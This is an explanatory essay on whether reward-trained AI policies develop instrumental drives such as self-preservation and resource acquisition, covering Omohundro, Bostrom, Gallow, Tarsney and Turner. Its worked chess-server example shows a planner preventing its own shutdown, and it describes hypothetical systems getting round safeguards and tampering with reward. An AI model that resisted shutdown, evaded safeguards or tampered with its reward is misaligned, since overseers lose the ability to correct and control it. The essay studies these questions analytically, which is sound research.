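# Whether policies trained by reward develop the drives that an explicit planner would derive

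## What the question is: drives, trained policies and planners

Reinforcement learning produces a computer program by trial and error. A training process scores what the program does and adjusts it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Such training has produced strong chess and Go players, theorem provers and part of the skill of recent general-purpose AI models. An older way to get purposeful behaviour is to program the purpose in. An *explicit planner* compares the predicted outcomes of its possible actions and picks the best by a stated measure. Given almost any goal, such a planner can work out that it will do better if it has more resources, has more control over its surroundings and continues to run. Researchers disagree about whether a system trained by reward comes to seek those things for the same reason, or only repeats what its training happened to reward.

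A thought experiment about a chess program illustrates the disagreement. Suppose the program is due to play ten games on a server in one evening, and wins six games in ten on average. The operator intends to shut the server down after the fifth game, but the program can send a command that postpones the shutdown until the tenth game is over. An explicit planner that tries to win as many games as possible, and whose model of the world covers the server as well as the board, predicts three wins if it leaves the shutdown alone and six if it postpones it. It therefore sends the command, even though nobody gave it a wish to survive. Ordinary chess programs have no such command and no model of the machine they run on.

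### From reward to policy

A *policy* is the trained system's rule for choosing an action in each situation. It is usually a neural network. A chess policy, for example, takes in a position and outputs a probability for each legal move. *Reward* is the number that the training process computes from behaviour and uses to adjust the policy. In chess, it might be 1 for a win and 0 for anything else.

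Training can start from a network whose moves are close to random. The network plays a game, drawing each move from its own probabilities, and receives a reward at the end. In a *policy gradient* method, training then adjusts the network's numerical settings a little, so that moves from a game that went better than usual become more likely in similar positions, and moves from a worse game become less likely. One game gives very little evidence about which move won it, but over many games the luck averages out, and moves that tend to come before wins become more likely, even those made long before the end. The method doesn't require anyone to know why a move helped, or the network to represent the reason.

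Other methods learn a value for each action, an estimate of the reward that will follow, and correct the estimate whenever the outcome differs from it. Both approaches are *model-free training*, which adjusts a policy from experienced reward without giving it a programmed model of the environment. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) describes the tradeoff between planning with a model and using stored values. Planning takes time and computation, but when one part of the environment changes, the planner can immediately adjust its choices elsewhere by using its model to work out the consequences. Stored values take little time or computation to use, but they are slow to correct because the learner has to experience the new consequences first.

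Suppose the operator now announces that a second machine will take over the unplayed games, play them equally well and have its wins counted in the same total. The planner recalculates and gets six wins whether or not it sends the command, so it no longer has a reason to send it. A policy that stores only how much reward postponing has brought in the past keeps sending the command until further training updates that stored value.

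"Model-free" describes how a network is trained, though, not what it computes afterwards. Training can build into the network any computation that raises reward. *Learned search* is look-ahead that a network does internally as a result of training, without anyone having programmed it. Much of the dispute is about how often networks learn to search and what that search covers.

### Three things that the word "maximize" runs together

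*Part 1: Key Concepts in RL*, from an introductory OpenAI course, notes that people often say "policy" when they mean "agent", as in "The policy is trying to maximize reward." That sentence is convenient shorthand, but it merges a fact about training with a claim about the finished network.

Training optimizes expected return, which is the total reward in a run, averaged over runs. It searches for the policy π that maximizes J(π) = E[R(τ)], where τ is one run of situations and actions under π and R(τ) is the total reward collected in that run. This describes the procedure that adjusts the network, and it holds regardless of how the network works inside.

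A trained policy aims at an outcome if a representation of that outcome inside the network steers its choices. The outcome need not involve reward. The policy draws an action a given the situation s, written a ~ π(·|s), and this rule contains no reward term. After training, the chess program may play a tournament without anyone computing a reward. Its network might pick moves because they lead towards checkmate, win pieces or raise a recorded score. It might also have no aim in this sense and simply map patterns on the board to moves.

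What the policy does is its behaviour, the moves themselves. Across the games of training, all of these networks could make the same ones.

The difference matters when circumstances change. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, an Alignment Forum post on how selection in training shapes an AI's motives, discusses systems that game the scoring of their tasks. If a system does this because it has one coherent aim of obtaining reward, a more capable system with the same aim has an incentive to find new ways to get it. If the gaming comes from a patchwork of aims tuned to the training tasks, the post argues that the system is unlikely to pursue unprecedented strategies competently. This is an argument about what to expect rather than a measurement, but it explains why good or bad behaviour in training reveals little about how a system will behave in new circumstances.

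### Reinforced and derived drives

A *drive* is a disposition to seek something useful for many goals, such as resources, survival or control, across many situations. A program with a drive to keep running would, for example, postpone shutdowns, avoid crashes and move to a more reliable machine when it had the chance. Postponing one shutdown on one server would not be enough to show that a program has this drive.

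A drive to seek something could arise in two ways. A *reinforced drive* exists because seeking that thing was followed by reward in training. A *derived drive* exists because the system works out that the thing serves its goal, whether or not training ever rewarded seeking it.

The planner on the server derives the act of postponing its shutdown. A network can acquire the same act through reinforcement. Suppose that its evenings on the server are part of training, that it receives reward for every win, and that it occasionally sends the postponing command by chance. It averages six wins on evenings when it sends the command and three on the others. Training therefore makes the command more likely, and after enough evenings the network sends it whenever a shutdown notice appears. The network need not represent a shutdown or the games it would have missed. An operator who compared its log with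 the planner's would find the same command after the same notice.

A simulation by Akam and colleagues shows how closely a trained policy can resemble a planner. They studied a laboratory task that psychologists use to tell planning from habit. In a simplified version, the subject chooses A or B. Choice A leads to state *a* 80% of the time and otherwise to state *b*; choice B does the reverse. At any moment one state gives a reward with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, and these probabilities swap from time to time. Suppose a subject picks B, happens to land in *a*, and gets a reward there. A planner should switch to A, which usually leads to *a*, whereas a simple learner repeats B because B was just rewarded. Researchers had taken the switch as a sign of planning. Akam and colleagues built an agent that learned from reward alone a fixed rule of the form "reward came in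 *a*, so choose A". It used no model and did not look ahead, yet both the classical analysis and an improved one would have classed it as a planner. It also got more reward than the simple learner, so a learner trained by reward has an incentive to acquire such a rule.

### Three tests

Flexible, sensible-looking behaviour is therefore weak evidence of a derived drive. Three more demanding questions help distinguish between the explanations better, though none is conclusive.

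The *novelty test* is whether the behaviour is new relative to training. If the chess network never sent the postponing command in training, reward for sending it cannot be the explanation. Deciding what counts as new is difficult. A network that learned to dismiss any message interrupting a game might dismiss its first shutdown notice out of the same habit. The less the behaviour resembles anything training rewarded, the stronger the evidence that it was derived, but judging the resemblance requires knowing what the training contained. A behaviour that fails the test may still be derived, since a planner can work out for itself something that training also rewarded.

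The *devaluation test* checks whether behaviour changes at once, without retraining, when the means stops being useful. Adams and Dickinson published the classic animal-learning experiment in 1981. They trained rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. Then they took the lever away, gave the rats free pellets and injected some of them with a drug that causes nausea, until those rats would no longer eat the pellets. When the lever returned, it no longer delivered anything, and the injected rats pressed it significantly less than the others from the start. Pressing had never made them sick, so they seem to have combined the knowledge that the lever brings pellets with the knowledge that pellets are now bad. *Predictive representations* (2024) explains that goal-directed control predicts the animal will stop pressing, because the outcome has lost its value, while habitual control predicts it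 will carry on, because nothing has devalued the action itself.

The amount of training can change whether an animal acts for an outcome or out of habit. In a follow-up experiment, Adams gave some rats 100 rewarded presses and others 500. Devaluing the reward sharply reduced pressing in the first group and had little effect in the second. An animal can evidently begin by acting for an outcome and end up with a habit, so we shouldn't assume that a heavily trained policy was goal-directed or habitual throughout training.

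Good versions of the test change the value of the outcome and as little else as possible. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, the animals ate their fill before each session of either the flavour they had worked for or a different one, so a general loss of appetite could not explain a drop in pressing. Two experiments in *Model-based learning protects against forming habits* suggest that the test also tracks planning in people, since signs of model-based learning during training predicted how sensitive a person's choices would later be to devaluation. The test detects insensitivity to consequences but does not identify the learning rule behind it. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) points out that some newer accounts trace habits to repetition alone instead of model-free learning.

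An experimenter can make a means useless by changing the value of its outcome or by changing what it leads to, and the difference matters for trained networks. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes both in a study with human participants, which swapped either the rewards at the ends of two sequences or the steps leading to them. On the chess server, the operator could change the value of an outcome by announcing that games after the fifth no longer count, or change what a shutdown leads to by bringing in the second machine.

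A system can adapt to changed rewards without looking ahead. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* describes how a system can do this with a stored table M(s, s′) of the expected time spent in each later state s′ after starting from s, with later visits counting for less. In simplified form, the value of s is the sum over s′ of M(s, s′) × R(s′). The values change as soon as the rewards R do, but if the routes between states change, the table is out of date until new experience corrects it. Adapting to a changed route is therefore better evidence of planning than adapting only to a changed reward. Fixed rules like the one in the simulation by Akam and colleagues also fail when routes change, so the experiment in *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* occasionally reversed which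 choice usually led to which state.

Two further conditions apply to a network. First, it must receive the news. A chess policy with no input about the second machine cannot respond to it, however well it plans. Second, training must not have covered the change, or the network may have learned two habits, one for each announcement. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar idea in its formal definition of an agent, which is roughly a system that would adapt its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. The devaluation test is narrower because it requires the system to adapt without retraining. A training process that reinforces rewarded behavior will eventually adapt even a policy with no foresight.

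The *causal test* is whether an internal computation of consequences produces the behaviour. Researchers can check this in an explicit planner by reading the program. In a trained network they have to look inside, and finding a prediction of the shutdown there is not enough, because the network might not use it. They need to alter the prediction while holding the input fixed. If changing "five games lost" to "none lost" inside the chess network stops the command, the prediction helped cause it. Animal research has a cruder counterpart. According to *Predictive representations*, rats with a disrupted prefrontal cortex can go on pressing for a devalued outcome. Such damage may upset several functions at once, as can a clumsy edit to a network, so a convincing result needs a specific change in behaviour that the experimenters predicted.

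There are three views about what such tests would find. The first is that drives follow from capable goal pursuit, however a system acquired its goals. Omohundro (2008) argued that even a chess-playing robot will resist shutdown unless its designers take special precautions. The second is that policies do what training reinforced. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that reward generally shapes a policy but is not what the policy pursues. The third accepts that reward works by reinforcement but holds that it can reinforce planning, so a network that began with no model of anything could come to derive drives that training never rewarded.

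## The case that capable goal pursuit derives the drives

The argument that drives follow from capable goal pursuit starts from a broad definition. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 conference talk, Omohundro (2009) defined an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to achieve it. Omohundro expected the same pressures to act on all such systems, whether engineers built them from neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. The argument therefore applies to a chess network trained by reward if the network fits the definition, but it gives no way to tell whether the network does.

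### The chess robot, drive by drive

*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) gives the fullest version of the example. A robot has a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, and the function rewards only winning as many games as possible against good players. The robot picks the actions with the highest expected number.

A robot built to win games can't win any more if someone unplugs it, so it gives a very low score to any future in which that happens, and preventing it becomes a subgoal. Damage and intrusion also threaten future games, so the robot has reason to harden its body, store its data in several places, run copies of itself elsewhere and guard against hackers. Its utility function contains no penalty for hurting the person trying to unplug it, so it could choose to do that too.

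The robot also has reason to protect its utility function. If a programmer changed the function to reward checkers too, the robot would play less chess, which is a loss by its current function. Omohundro allowed for exceptions. A system might delete a part of its utility function that takes up a lot of storage and that it never expects to use. A defeated system might accept a partial change of goal to avoid destruction.

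More computing power would let the robot calculate further ahead, and money would buy chess books and tutors. The robot therefore has reason to acquire both, even by breaking into computers or robbing banks if nothing in its goal counts against that. It also has reason to use its resources efficiently. Finding a better search algorithm takes effort once and helps in every later game, so the robot gains most by finding it early.

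Rewriting its own program is the riskiest of these steps. A faster algorithm would help in all later games, but a mistake that subtly altered the goal would harm them all. In the talk, Omohundro concluded that such a system would first study itself to work out exactly what its goal is. If its designers tried to stop it from changing its code, it would look for a way around the barrier, perhaps by building a second system to run the improved version.

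Omohundro also argued that a system with inconsistent preferences would come to resemble an explicit planner. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will travel in circles, using time and energy without ending up better off by its own standards. According to the expected utility theorem, an agent can avoid this kind of waste only by acting as if it maximized the expected value of some utility function. A system that inspects and rewrites itself would look for such inconsistencies and remove them. This step is weaker than the others because it assumes a system that already improves itself for the sake of a goal, so it doesn't apply to a network that only an outside training process can change. How much an agent loses through inconsistency also depends on its surroundings, and one that never meets anyone ready to exploit its inconsistencies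 may lose very little.

Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reduced each drive to a conditional. For example, if your goal is to play good chess, and being turned off means playing none, then you should try to stay on. "Perverse" goals, such as the goal of turning yourself off, are exceptions. "Should" here describes what would serve the goal, but a system will act accordingly only if it works this out or has picked up the behaviour in some other way.

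### Bostrom's version

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) split the argument into two theses. The *orthogonality thesis* holds that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goals could be, a final goal being one that an agent pursues for its own sake. The *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that achieving some intermediate goals would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His examples were self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

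Bostrom attached more qualifications to the list than Omohundro had. An agent that can copy itself need not care much about any particular copy, as long as something with its goals continues to exist. Intelligence takes resources to maintain, and a sea squirt larva digests part of its own brain once it has attached itself to a rock for life. An agent with access to good advice may not need more intelligence either. Gathering resources may not be worth the effort for an agent that lacks the technology to do it easily or that faces equally strong competitors. But an agent with a modest goal won't necessarily behave modestly. One that has to make exactly 32 paperclips could keep using resources to check its count, if checking had no downside and it had nothing better to do.

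Bostrom also disliked the word "drive", because it suggests an urge that people feel and sometimes resist. Most people file tax returns because they see what will happen if they don't, not because they have a drive to do so. On this account, a derived drive is a conclusion that an agent reaches repeatedly because circumstances keep supporting it. It should disappear as soon as the means stops being useful, and the devaluation test checks for this.

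### Drives as a property of plans

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute restated the case in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) says the book's thesis is that people who build superhuman AI will, by default, lose control of it. *"Intelligent" (Usually) Implies "Incorrigible"*, in the book's online supplement, argues that solving hard real-world problems requires finding unanticipated strategies and getting around obstacles. A safeguard or a planned shutdown is also an obstacle whenever it stands between the system and its objective, so the kind of thinking that produces a clever engineering solution will also produce a way past the safeguard.

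If this is right, the drives depend little on how the planner came about. Plans that succeed would tend to include staying on and having enough resources, whether an engineer wrote the search by hand or a training process produced it. *Instrumental Convergence*, another page of the supplement, adds that nobody has to program such desires in, and that they appear once a system understands its environment and its own place in it well enough.

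Yudkowsky and Soares accept that planning comes in degrees. *The Road to Wanting* starts with a thermostat whose thermometer has stuck at 67°F. It runs the heater indefinitely because it doesn't predict that the reading will rise, and so has nothing to revise when it doesn't. The next example is the digger wasp, which the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre studied. A wasp drags a cricket to her burrow, goes inside to inspect it, then comes out to fetch the cricket. When Fabre moved the cricket a few inches during the inspection, the wasp dragged it back and inspected the burrow again, up to forty times in a row. In another colony, a wasp seemed to catch on after two or three repetitions and took the cricket straight in. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that the second wasp may only have been following a higher-level rule about skipping steps. Akam and colleagues' simulation raised the same difficulty,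 since a fixed rule there produced behavior that looked like planning. The argument about plans applies to a system only to the extent that the system actually compares plans.

### The tournament with a price on survival

In the thought experiment about the chess server, the shutdown was certain and the command that postponed it was free. Suppose instead that there is only a 30% chance that the operator will switch the program off after game five, and that preventing this takes up the time of one game. The program still has ten games to play and still wins each with probability 0.6. Its expected number of wins is then:

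- if it leaves the switch alone, 5 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 5 × 0.6 = 5.1
- if it prevents the shutdown, 9 × 0.6 = 5.4

A planner that counts wins over the whole evening therefore gives up a game to keep the server running.

More generally, let q be the chance of a shutdown, n the number of games that would come after it, and c the number of games the planner must give up to prevent it. Prevention increases expected wins when q × n is greater than c. In the tournament, q × n is 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 and c is 1, so the planner prevents the shutdown. The chance of winning a game does not appear in this condition, so a poor player has the same reason to act as a strong one. If prevention took two games, the planner would leave the switch alone, because 1.5 is less than 2. It would also leave the switch alone if prevention took one game but the chance of shutdown were below 20%.

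Now suppose the program's objective counts only the current game. Preventing the shutdown gains it nothing, however likely the shutdown is, because the games it would save don't count. If sending the command meant giving up the current game, the program would do worse by its objective.

### Four conditions for deriving a drive

The calculation requires four things, and the first is a *goal that reaches past the present episode*. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish, such as a single game. Bostrom's argument for self-preservation also starts with a final goal that extends into the future. How far the goal must extend depends on how much the program gives up by acting. If the program counts wins only up to game eight, leaving the switch alone gives an expected 4.26 wins and acting gives 4.2, so it leaves the switch alone. If it counts wins up to game nine, leaving the switch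 alone gives 4.68 and acting gives 4.8, so it acts.

The program also needs a *model that includes itself and its switch*. It must represent the 30% risk and the fact that a shutdown would end its games. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The Fantasies Around Basic AI Drives* (2018) objects to the chess example on this ground. It argues that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the search space its designers defined, so a strategy outside that space cannot serve the goal. The objection is sound for a program that models only board positions. It doesn't apply to Omohundro's robot, which by assumption acts in the world and can predict what happens there. Which of the four conditions a real chess or proof system meets depends on its inputs, actions and training.

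Information about the switch is useful only if the program also has an *action that affects it*, and an unreliable action may not be enough. If the program gives up one of its first five games to send a command that works with probability s, its expected number of wins is 4.5 + 0.9s. This exceeds the 5.1 expected without the command only when s is more than two thirds.

Finally, the program needs *enough search to connect the action to the goal*. It has to consider a command that changes nothing on the board, follow its effects over several games, and compare the result with playing on. An explicit planner can do this if its designers let it look far enough ahead. A trained network would need learned search, or some other internal computation with the same result.

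If any of these conditions is missing, the program no longer derives the act, though it might still have learned it from reward. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, makes a similar distinction using Aristotle's notion of hypothetical necessity, which concerns what must be in place for a given end to come about. When an AI system pursues an end imposed by its designers over a long period in a particular environment, certain means become necessary. Fourie adds that training, user requests and infrastructure can also combine by chance to produce behaviour that looks the same but doesn't follow from the end. A drive is derived only if the four conditions hold across many situations.

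### Objections from decision theory

Even for an agent that meets all four conditions, securing survival or resources may require giving up more than they are worth. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow argues that Bostrom moves too quickly from claiming that something would be valuable to have to claiming that it is rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help most people with their projects, yet few try to become billionaires, because the attempt would take most of their time and probably fail. In the tournament, protection from the shutdown is worth 0.9 wins to the program, so it should accept protection if that means giving up 0.6 wins, but not if it means giving up 1.2.

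Some people reply that a superintelligent agent would see little downside to such things. Gallow answers that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so the reply is a claim about the agent's desires, and the orthogonality thesis was supposed to rule out guessing those.

Gallow then asks what we could predict about an ideally rational agent, Sia, if we knew nothing about its desires. The model assigns a number to every complete way the world could go, according to how well it satisfies Sia. The numbers are random and independent, and each is as likely to lie a given distance above a common average as below it. For any two acts in a one-off decision, Sia is then exactly as likely to prefer one as the other, because every set of desires is as probable as the set that reverses its preferences. For example, a program that maximizes wins prevents the shutdown, while one that minimizes them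 leaves the switch alone.

Some biases do appear when there are more options or several stages. Sia tends to favour acts that leave less to chance, and it tends to keep its desires. Suppose it can either keep its desires and later choose freely between *a* and *b*, or change them in a way that will make it choose *a*. The possible outcomes are *a* with its desires kept, *b* with its desires kept, and *a* with its desires changed. Sia will prefer the change only if the third outcome is the best, which happens a third of the time if the three values come from the same distribution. For a similar reason, Sia favours choices that lead to more choices. If it can take the first of ten prizes or wait and choose among the others, the first is its favourite only one time in ten.

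Gallow denies that this amounts to a drive to survive. In one example, Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game and leaves it alive, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Playing opens up more later choices, so an agent with random desires is more likely to play than to take the safe option. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources or better thinking, and concludes that the biases that do exist give at best weak support to Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome of building a superintelligence.

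These results are evidence against predicting an agent's behaviour when nothing is known about its goals. They are much weaker evidence against Omohundro's argument about the robot, because the robot's goal is known. In Gallow's model, how much Sia likes a world with eight wins gives no information about how much it likes a world with nine. A goal of winning games connects the two, and the tournament calculation depends on that connection. Gallow accepts that a system trained for a task may be more likely to want to perform it, but sets the point aside. The point is central for trained policies, because whether they develop the drives depends on what goal, if any, the training produced.

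*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) partly defends convergence. It measures an agent's power by the set of lotteries the agent can bring about, where a lottery assigns probabilities to final outcomes. Suppose one option gives access to every lottery that another does, and to some more. The additional lotteries can't make the agent's best prospect worse, and for some goals they make it better. An agent with randomly generated goals is therefore more likely than not to choose the option that gives it more power. If that option extends the set of lotteries in every direction, practically any agent that prefers some outcomes to others will choose it, and will accept at least a small sacrifice or risk to get it.

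Survival fits this scheme fairly well. On Tarsney's account, survival is useful because it preserves options. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and a surviving agent could usually produce the same lottery by doing nothing. Gallow's roulette case is different because the safe option ends the game, so staying alive brings no further choices.

Tarsney also sets out the defence's limits. Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so neither option keeps open everything the other does. In the tournament, leaving the switch alone keeps a 70% chance of playing all ten games, while preventing the shutdown gives up one game for certain. A program that aims to win as many games as possible prevents the shutdown. One that aims only to win all ten leaves the switch alone, because preventing the shutdown would make that impossible.

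Tarsney proves that no better measure of power can remove this problem, using a choice between two kinds of influence over ten possible outcomes. The first option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and gives the other nine equal chances. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4 and leaves the others at 1/12 each. An agent that is content with every outcome but one prefers the first option, because it is then certain to be content. An agent that is content with only one outcome prefers the second, because 1/4 is better than 1/9. Predicting an agent's choice therefore requires some knowledge of the goals that such agents tend to have.

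Tarsney expects convergence to predict most about an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly any agent that maximizes expected utility would want such power, unless the downsides were very large or the agent's prospects were already excellent. Convergence would predict much less about an agent with many rivals of similar strength, for which seeking power is risky and rules out other good things.

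Self-improvement is one of the less secure drives on the original lists. Gallow points out that an agent can't easily foresee what it will choose once it thinks better, so improving itself may leave more to chance. Salib (2026) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that the familiar reasons people have to fear more capable AI apply equally to an AI considering whether to create a more capable successor by improving itself, and expects systems that could improve themselves to avoid doing so. Omohundro had already noted the danger that a modification might change the system's goal, but expected careful self-study to deal with it.

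### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner and colleagues (2021) proved a related result about optimal policies, those that collect as much reward as any policy could. Their setting has a finite set of states, each with a reward, and an agent that maximizes the sum of its rewards over time, with later ones counting for less. They showed that in environments with suitable symmetries, keeping more options open is optimal for most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states. Suppose, for example, that a shutdown leads to one permanent state, while staying on gives a choice of three others. A far-sighted agent heads for the best of the four, which is one of the other three in three quarters of the shufflings. The result concerns how many reward functions make staying on optimal. It doesn't cover how training arrives at a policy, which will often fall short of the optimum. Two chess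 policies can collect the same reward in every training game and still respond differently to their first shutdown notice. According to Tarsney, theorems of this kind, including a later one by Krakovna and Kramar (2023), assume an agent that maximizes a sum of rewards or has been trained to do so. Opponents of this view dispute whether reward training produces an agent that pursues anything of the sort.

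## The case that a policy does what was reinforced

Much writing about AI risk assumes that a trained agent wants reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that a reinforcement learning agent keeps trying to maximize the rewards it learned to expect in training, even if none arrive after deployment. On this view, a clever agent would notice that it could get more reward by changing the memory location that holds the reward than by doing its task, just as a grizzly bear loses interest in a trainer's games once it learns where the fish come from. Because people might undo the change or turn the computer off, the goal of getting reward would also give the agent reason to deceive them and protect itself.

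In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner rejects the starting assumption that trained agents pursue reward. He had still believed it when he wrote his doctoral thesis on reinforcement learning theory. By 2022 he thought it was a claim about what training produces and needed an argument, and that the usual arguments for it failed.

### Reward as an updater of cognition

Turner begins with someone eating pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in the brain, and that reward makes the thoughts and decisions that led to the pizza more likely in similar situations. Those thoughts were probably about seeing friends, the shop being nearby and how to pick up a slice. If the person had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, that thought would become more likely too, and someone who often thought this way might come to care about reward for its own sake. But receiving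 reward doesn't by itself produce thoughts about reward.

Turner suggests calling reward a "cognition-updater" to avoid the pleasant associations of the word "reward". Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that get trash into the can, such as recognizing a piece of trash and moving an arm towards it. Later the robot learns what the button does and considers pressing it. It correctly predicts that doing so would make it press the button more often in future. Turner asks why the robot would want that, since training has never strengthened a decision made in order to get the button pressed.

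The essay defines a *reward optimizer* as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. A chess program would face this choice if it could either write a false win into the file that training uses to compute its reward, or win a real game that nobody will score. The definition covers only what the agent chooses, so a program could meet it out of habit, without any internal representation of reward.

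Turner accepted that reward could become a goal. Some people care about reward for its own sake, and he expected intelligent trained agents to care about it too, but less than about other things. He also accepted that a robot that hit the button by accident early in training would become more likely to hit it again, and advised keeping the button out of reach until the robot could understand what pressing it would do. AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximizes reward by definition, would take control of its reward, but Turner saw no reason to think that real training produces anything like it.

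### The update, term by term

The mathematics of policy gradient methods shows where reward enters. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a family of update rules called REINFORCE. In its basic form, the rule is

Δθ = α (R − b) ∇ log π(a|s)

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and Δθ for the change in them after the policy has taken action a in situation s. The last term, ∇ log π(a|s), gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the logarithm of the action's probability rises as that parameter increases. Moving the parameters a little in this direction therefore makes the action more likely.

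R is the reward that followed the action. The baseline b is the value R is compared with, often the average reward so far. The action becomes more likely when R is above b and less likely when it is below. The learning rate α is a small positive number that scales the step.

Suppose a chess network gives probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% to moves A, B and C. It computes a score for each move, and each probability is proportional to e raised to that move's score. The network plays B and wins, so R is 1. It usually wins six games in ten, so b is 0.6, and α is 0.1. For simplicity, the three scores are the parameters. The gradient is then 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 for B, and minus the move's own probability for each of the others. The score of B rises by 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.028, while those of A and C fall by 0.02 and 0.008. The probability of B rises from 30% to about 30.9%. After a loss, R − b would have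 been −0.6 and the probability would have dropped to about 28.6%.

If the network wins 60% of the games in which it plays B, these rises and falls cancel out on average, because 0.6 × 0.4 equals 0.4 × 0.6. If it wins 70% of them, R − b averages 0.1 and B gradually becomes more common. The logarithm corrects for how seldom the policy tries unlikely actions. The gradient of log π is the gradient of π divided by π, so a rare action gets a proportionally larger push each time it occurs. Williams showed that the average update points in the direction that increases expected reward fastest, for tasks with immediate reward and for some with delayed reward. *REINFORCE Algorithms*, a page from a survey of the field, notes that Williams also combined these rules with backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients in a neural network.

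In this formula, reward only affects the size and direction of an update to the probability of an action that the policy has already taken. The network doesn't need to receive R as an input or represent it. But the formula doesn't rule out a network that predicts reward and acts on the prediction. The update changes the action's probability through whatever parameters affect it, which may include parameters involved in predicting reward.

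Turner corrected the essay twice. He had originally written that reward in policy gradient methods reinforces the computations that came before it. In November 2022 he withdrew this as a general claim and wrote instead that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations. In September 2023 he added that the essay is about model-free policy gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO. Researchers dispute how far the argument extends to AlphaZero, a game-playing system that also uses programmed search.

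### Actions that training never tries

An update of this kind directly reinforces only actions that the policy takes. Suppose a chess network has a one-in-a-million chance per game of sending some useful command, and that it plays 100,000 training games. The chance that it sends the command at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.095

Training thus has about a 90% chance of never reinforcing the command directly, however much reward it would have brought. The network would have to play about 693,000 games to have an even chance of trying the command at least once. With the learning rate and baseline used above, a single win after the command would raise its score by only 0.04, and its probability from 1 in a million to about 1.04 in a million.

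Turner used the same idea against theorems that guarantee an algorithm will find the policy with the most reward. One such algorithm, value iteration, keeps a table of how good each state is and repeatedly passes the value of each state back to the states that lead to it. If a drug on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, its value would eventually be passed back to the agent's location, and the agent would travel to get it. People don't learn like this, because they never try most of the things they could do. A real AI that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself, so Turner concluded that we can learn little about real agents from these theorems. The objection also applies to the grizzly bear argument, which relies on what an optimal policy would do.

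The arithmetic has a limit, however, because a network computes the probabilities of all actions in all situations from shared parameters. Training on one action can therefore change the probability of another that the policy has never tried. Suppose the command removes an interruption, and the network often gets reward for closing pop-up messages, which also interrupt its games. A parameter that raises the scores of actions that remove interruptions may then grow. If this adds 10 to the command's score relative to the alternatives, its odds rise by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000, and its probability goes from one in a million to about 2%. In the next 100 games the network would probably send the command at least once, and training could then reinforce it directly.

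Shared parameters can also make an untried action less likely. The calculation with 100,000 games therefore shows only that the command was probably never rewarded directly. The policy might carry over from other tasks a habit of dismissing interruptions, or a general ability to work out what an action will lead to.

### The argument from selection

A common objection to Turner is based on the whole course of training instead of a single update. Training favours policies that get a lot of reward, so it should eventually produce one whose goal is reward.

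Turner replied that the same reasoning would give the wrong answer about evolution, because selecting for something does not, in general, produce a system that pursues it. Natural selection favoured organisms with high inclusive genetic fitness, roughly their success in passing on genes directly and through relatives. It produced people who care about food, friends and children, and who seldom try to make as many copies of their genes as possible.

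He also pointed out that selecting for reward selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. Suppose an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. An agent that seeks reward, one that seeks the goal and one that seeks red things will do equally well in training.

Turner similarly addressed the question of why a robot wouldn't notice early on that putting away trash leads to reward, and learn to do it for the reward. He answered that if the robot works in a blue room, one could just as well ask why it doesn't learn to put away trash for the sake of the blue walls.

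The comparison with blue walls is less convincing when training covers many tasks, because reward accompanies success in all of them and blue walls do so in only one room. Turner wrote in 2022 that, with a broad range of tasks, many of them might reinforce thinking about reward, while only a few would reinforce each task-specific habit. He added that such training selects just as strongly for agents that simply do what it rewards.

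*Physics of RL*, a 2026 post, turned this into a mathematical model. It sorts a system's attempts at each task into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that rely on task-specific skills. Training on one task can also affect behaviour on others, which is why variety matters. Suppose a success strengthens a general habit by 1 unit on the task at hand and by 0.01 units on every other task. One success on each of 1,000 tasks then strengthens the habit by about 11 units on every task, while a trick that works on only one task gains 1 unit.

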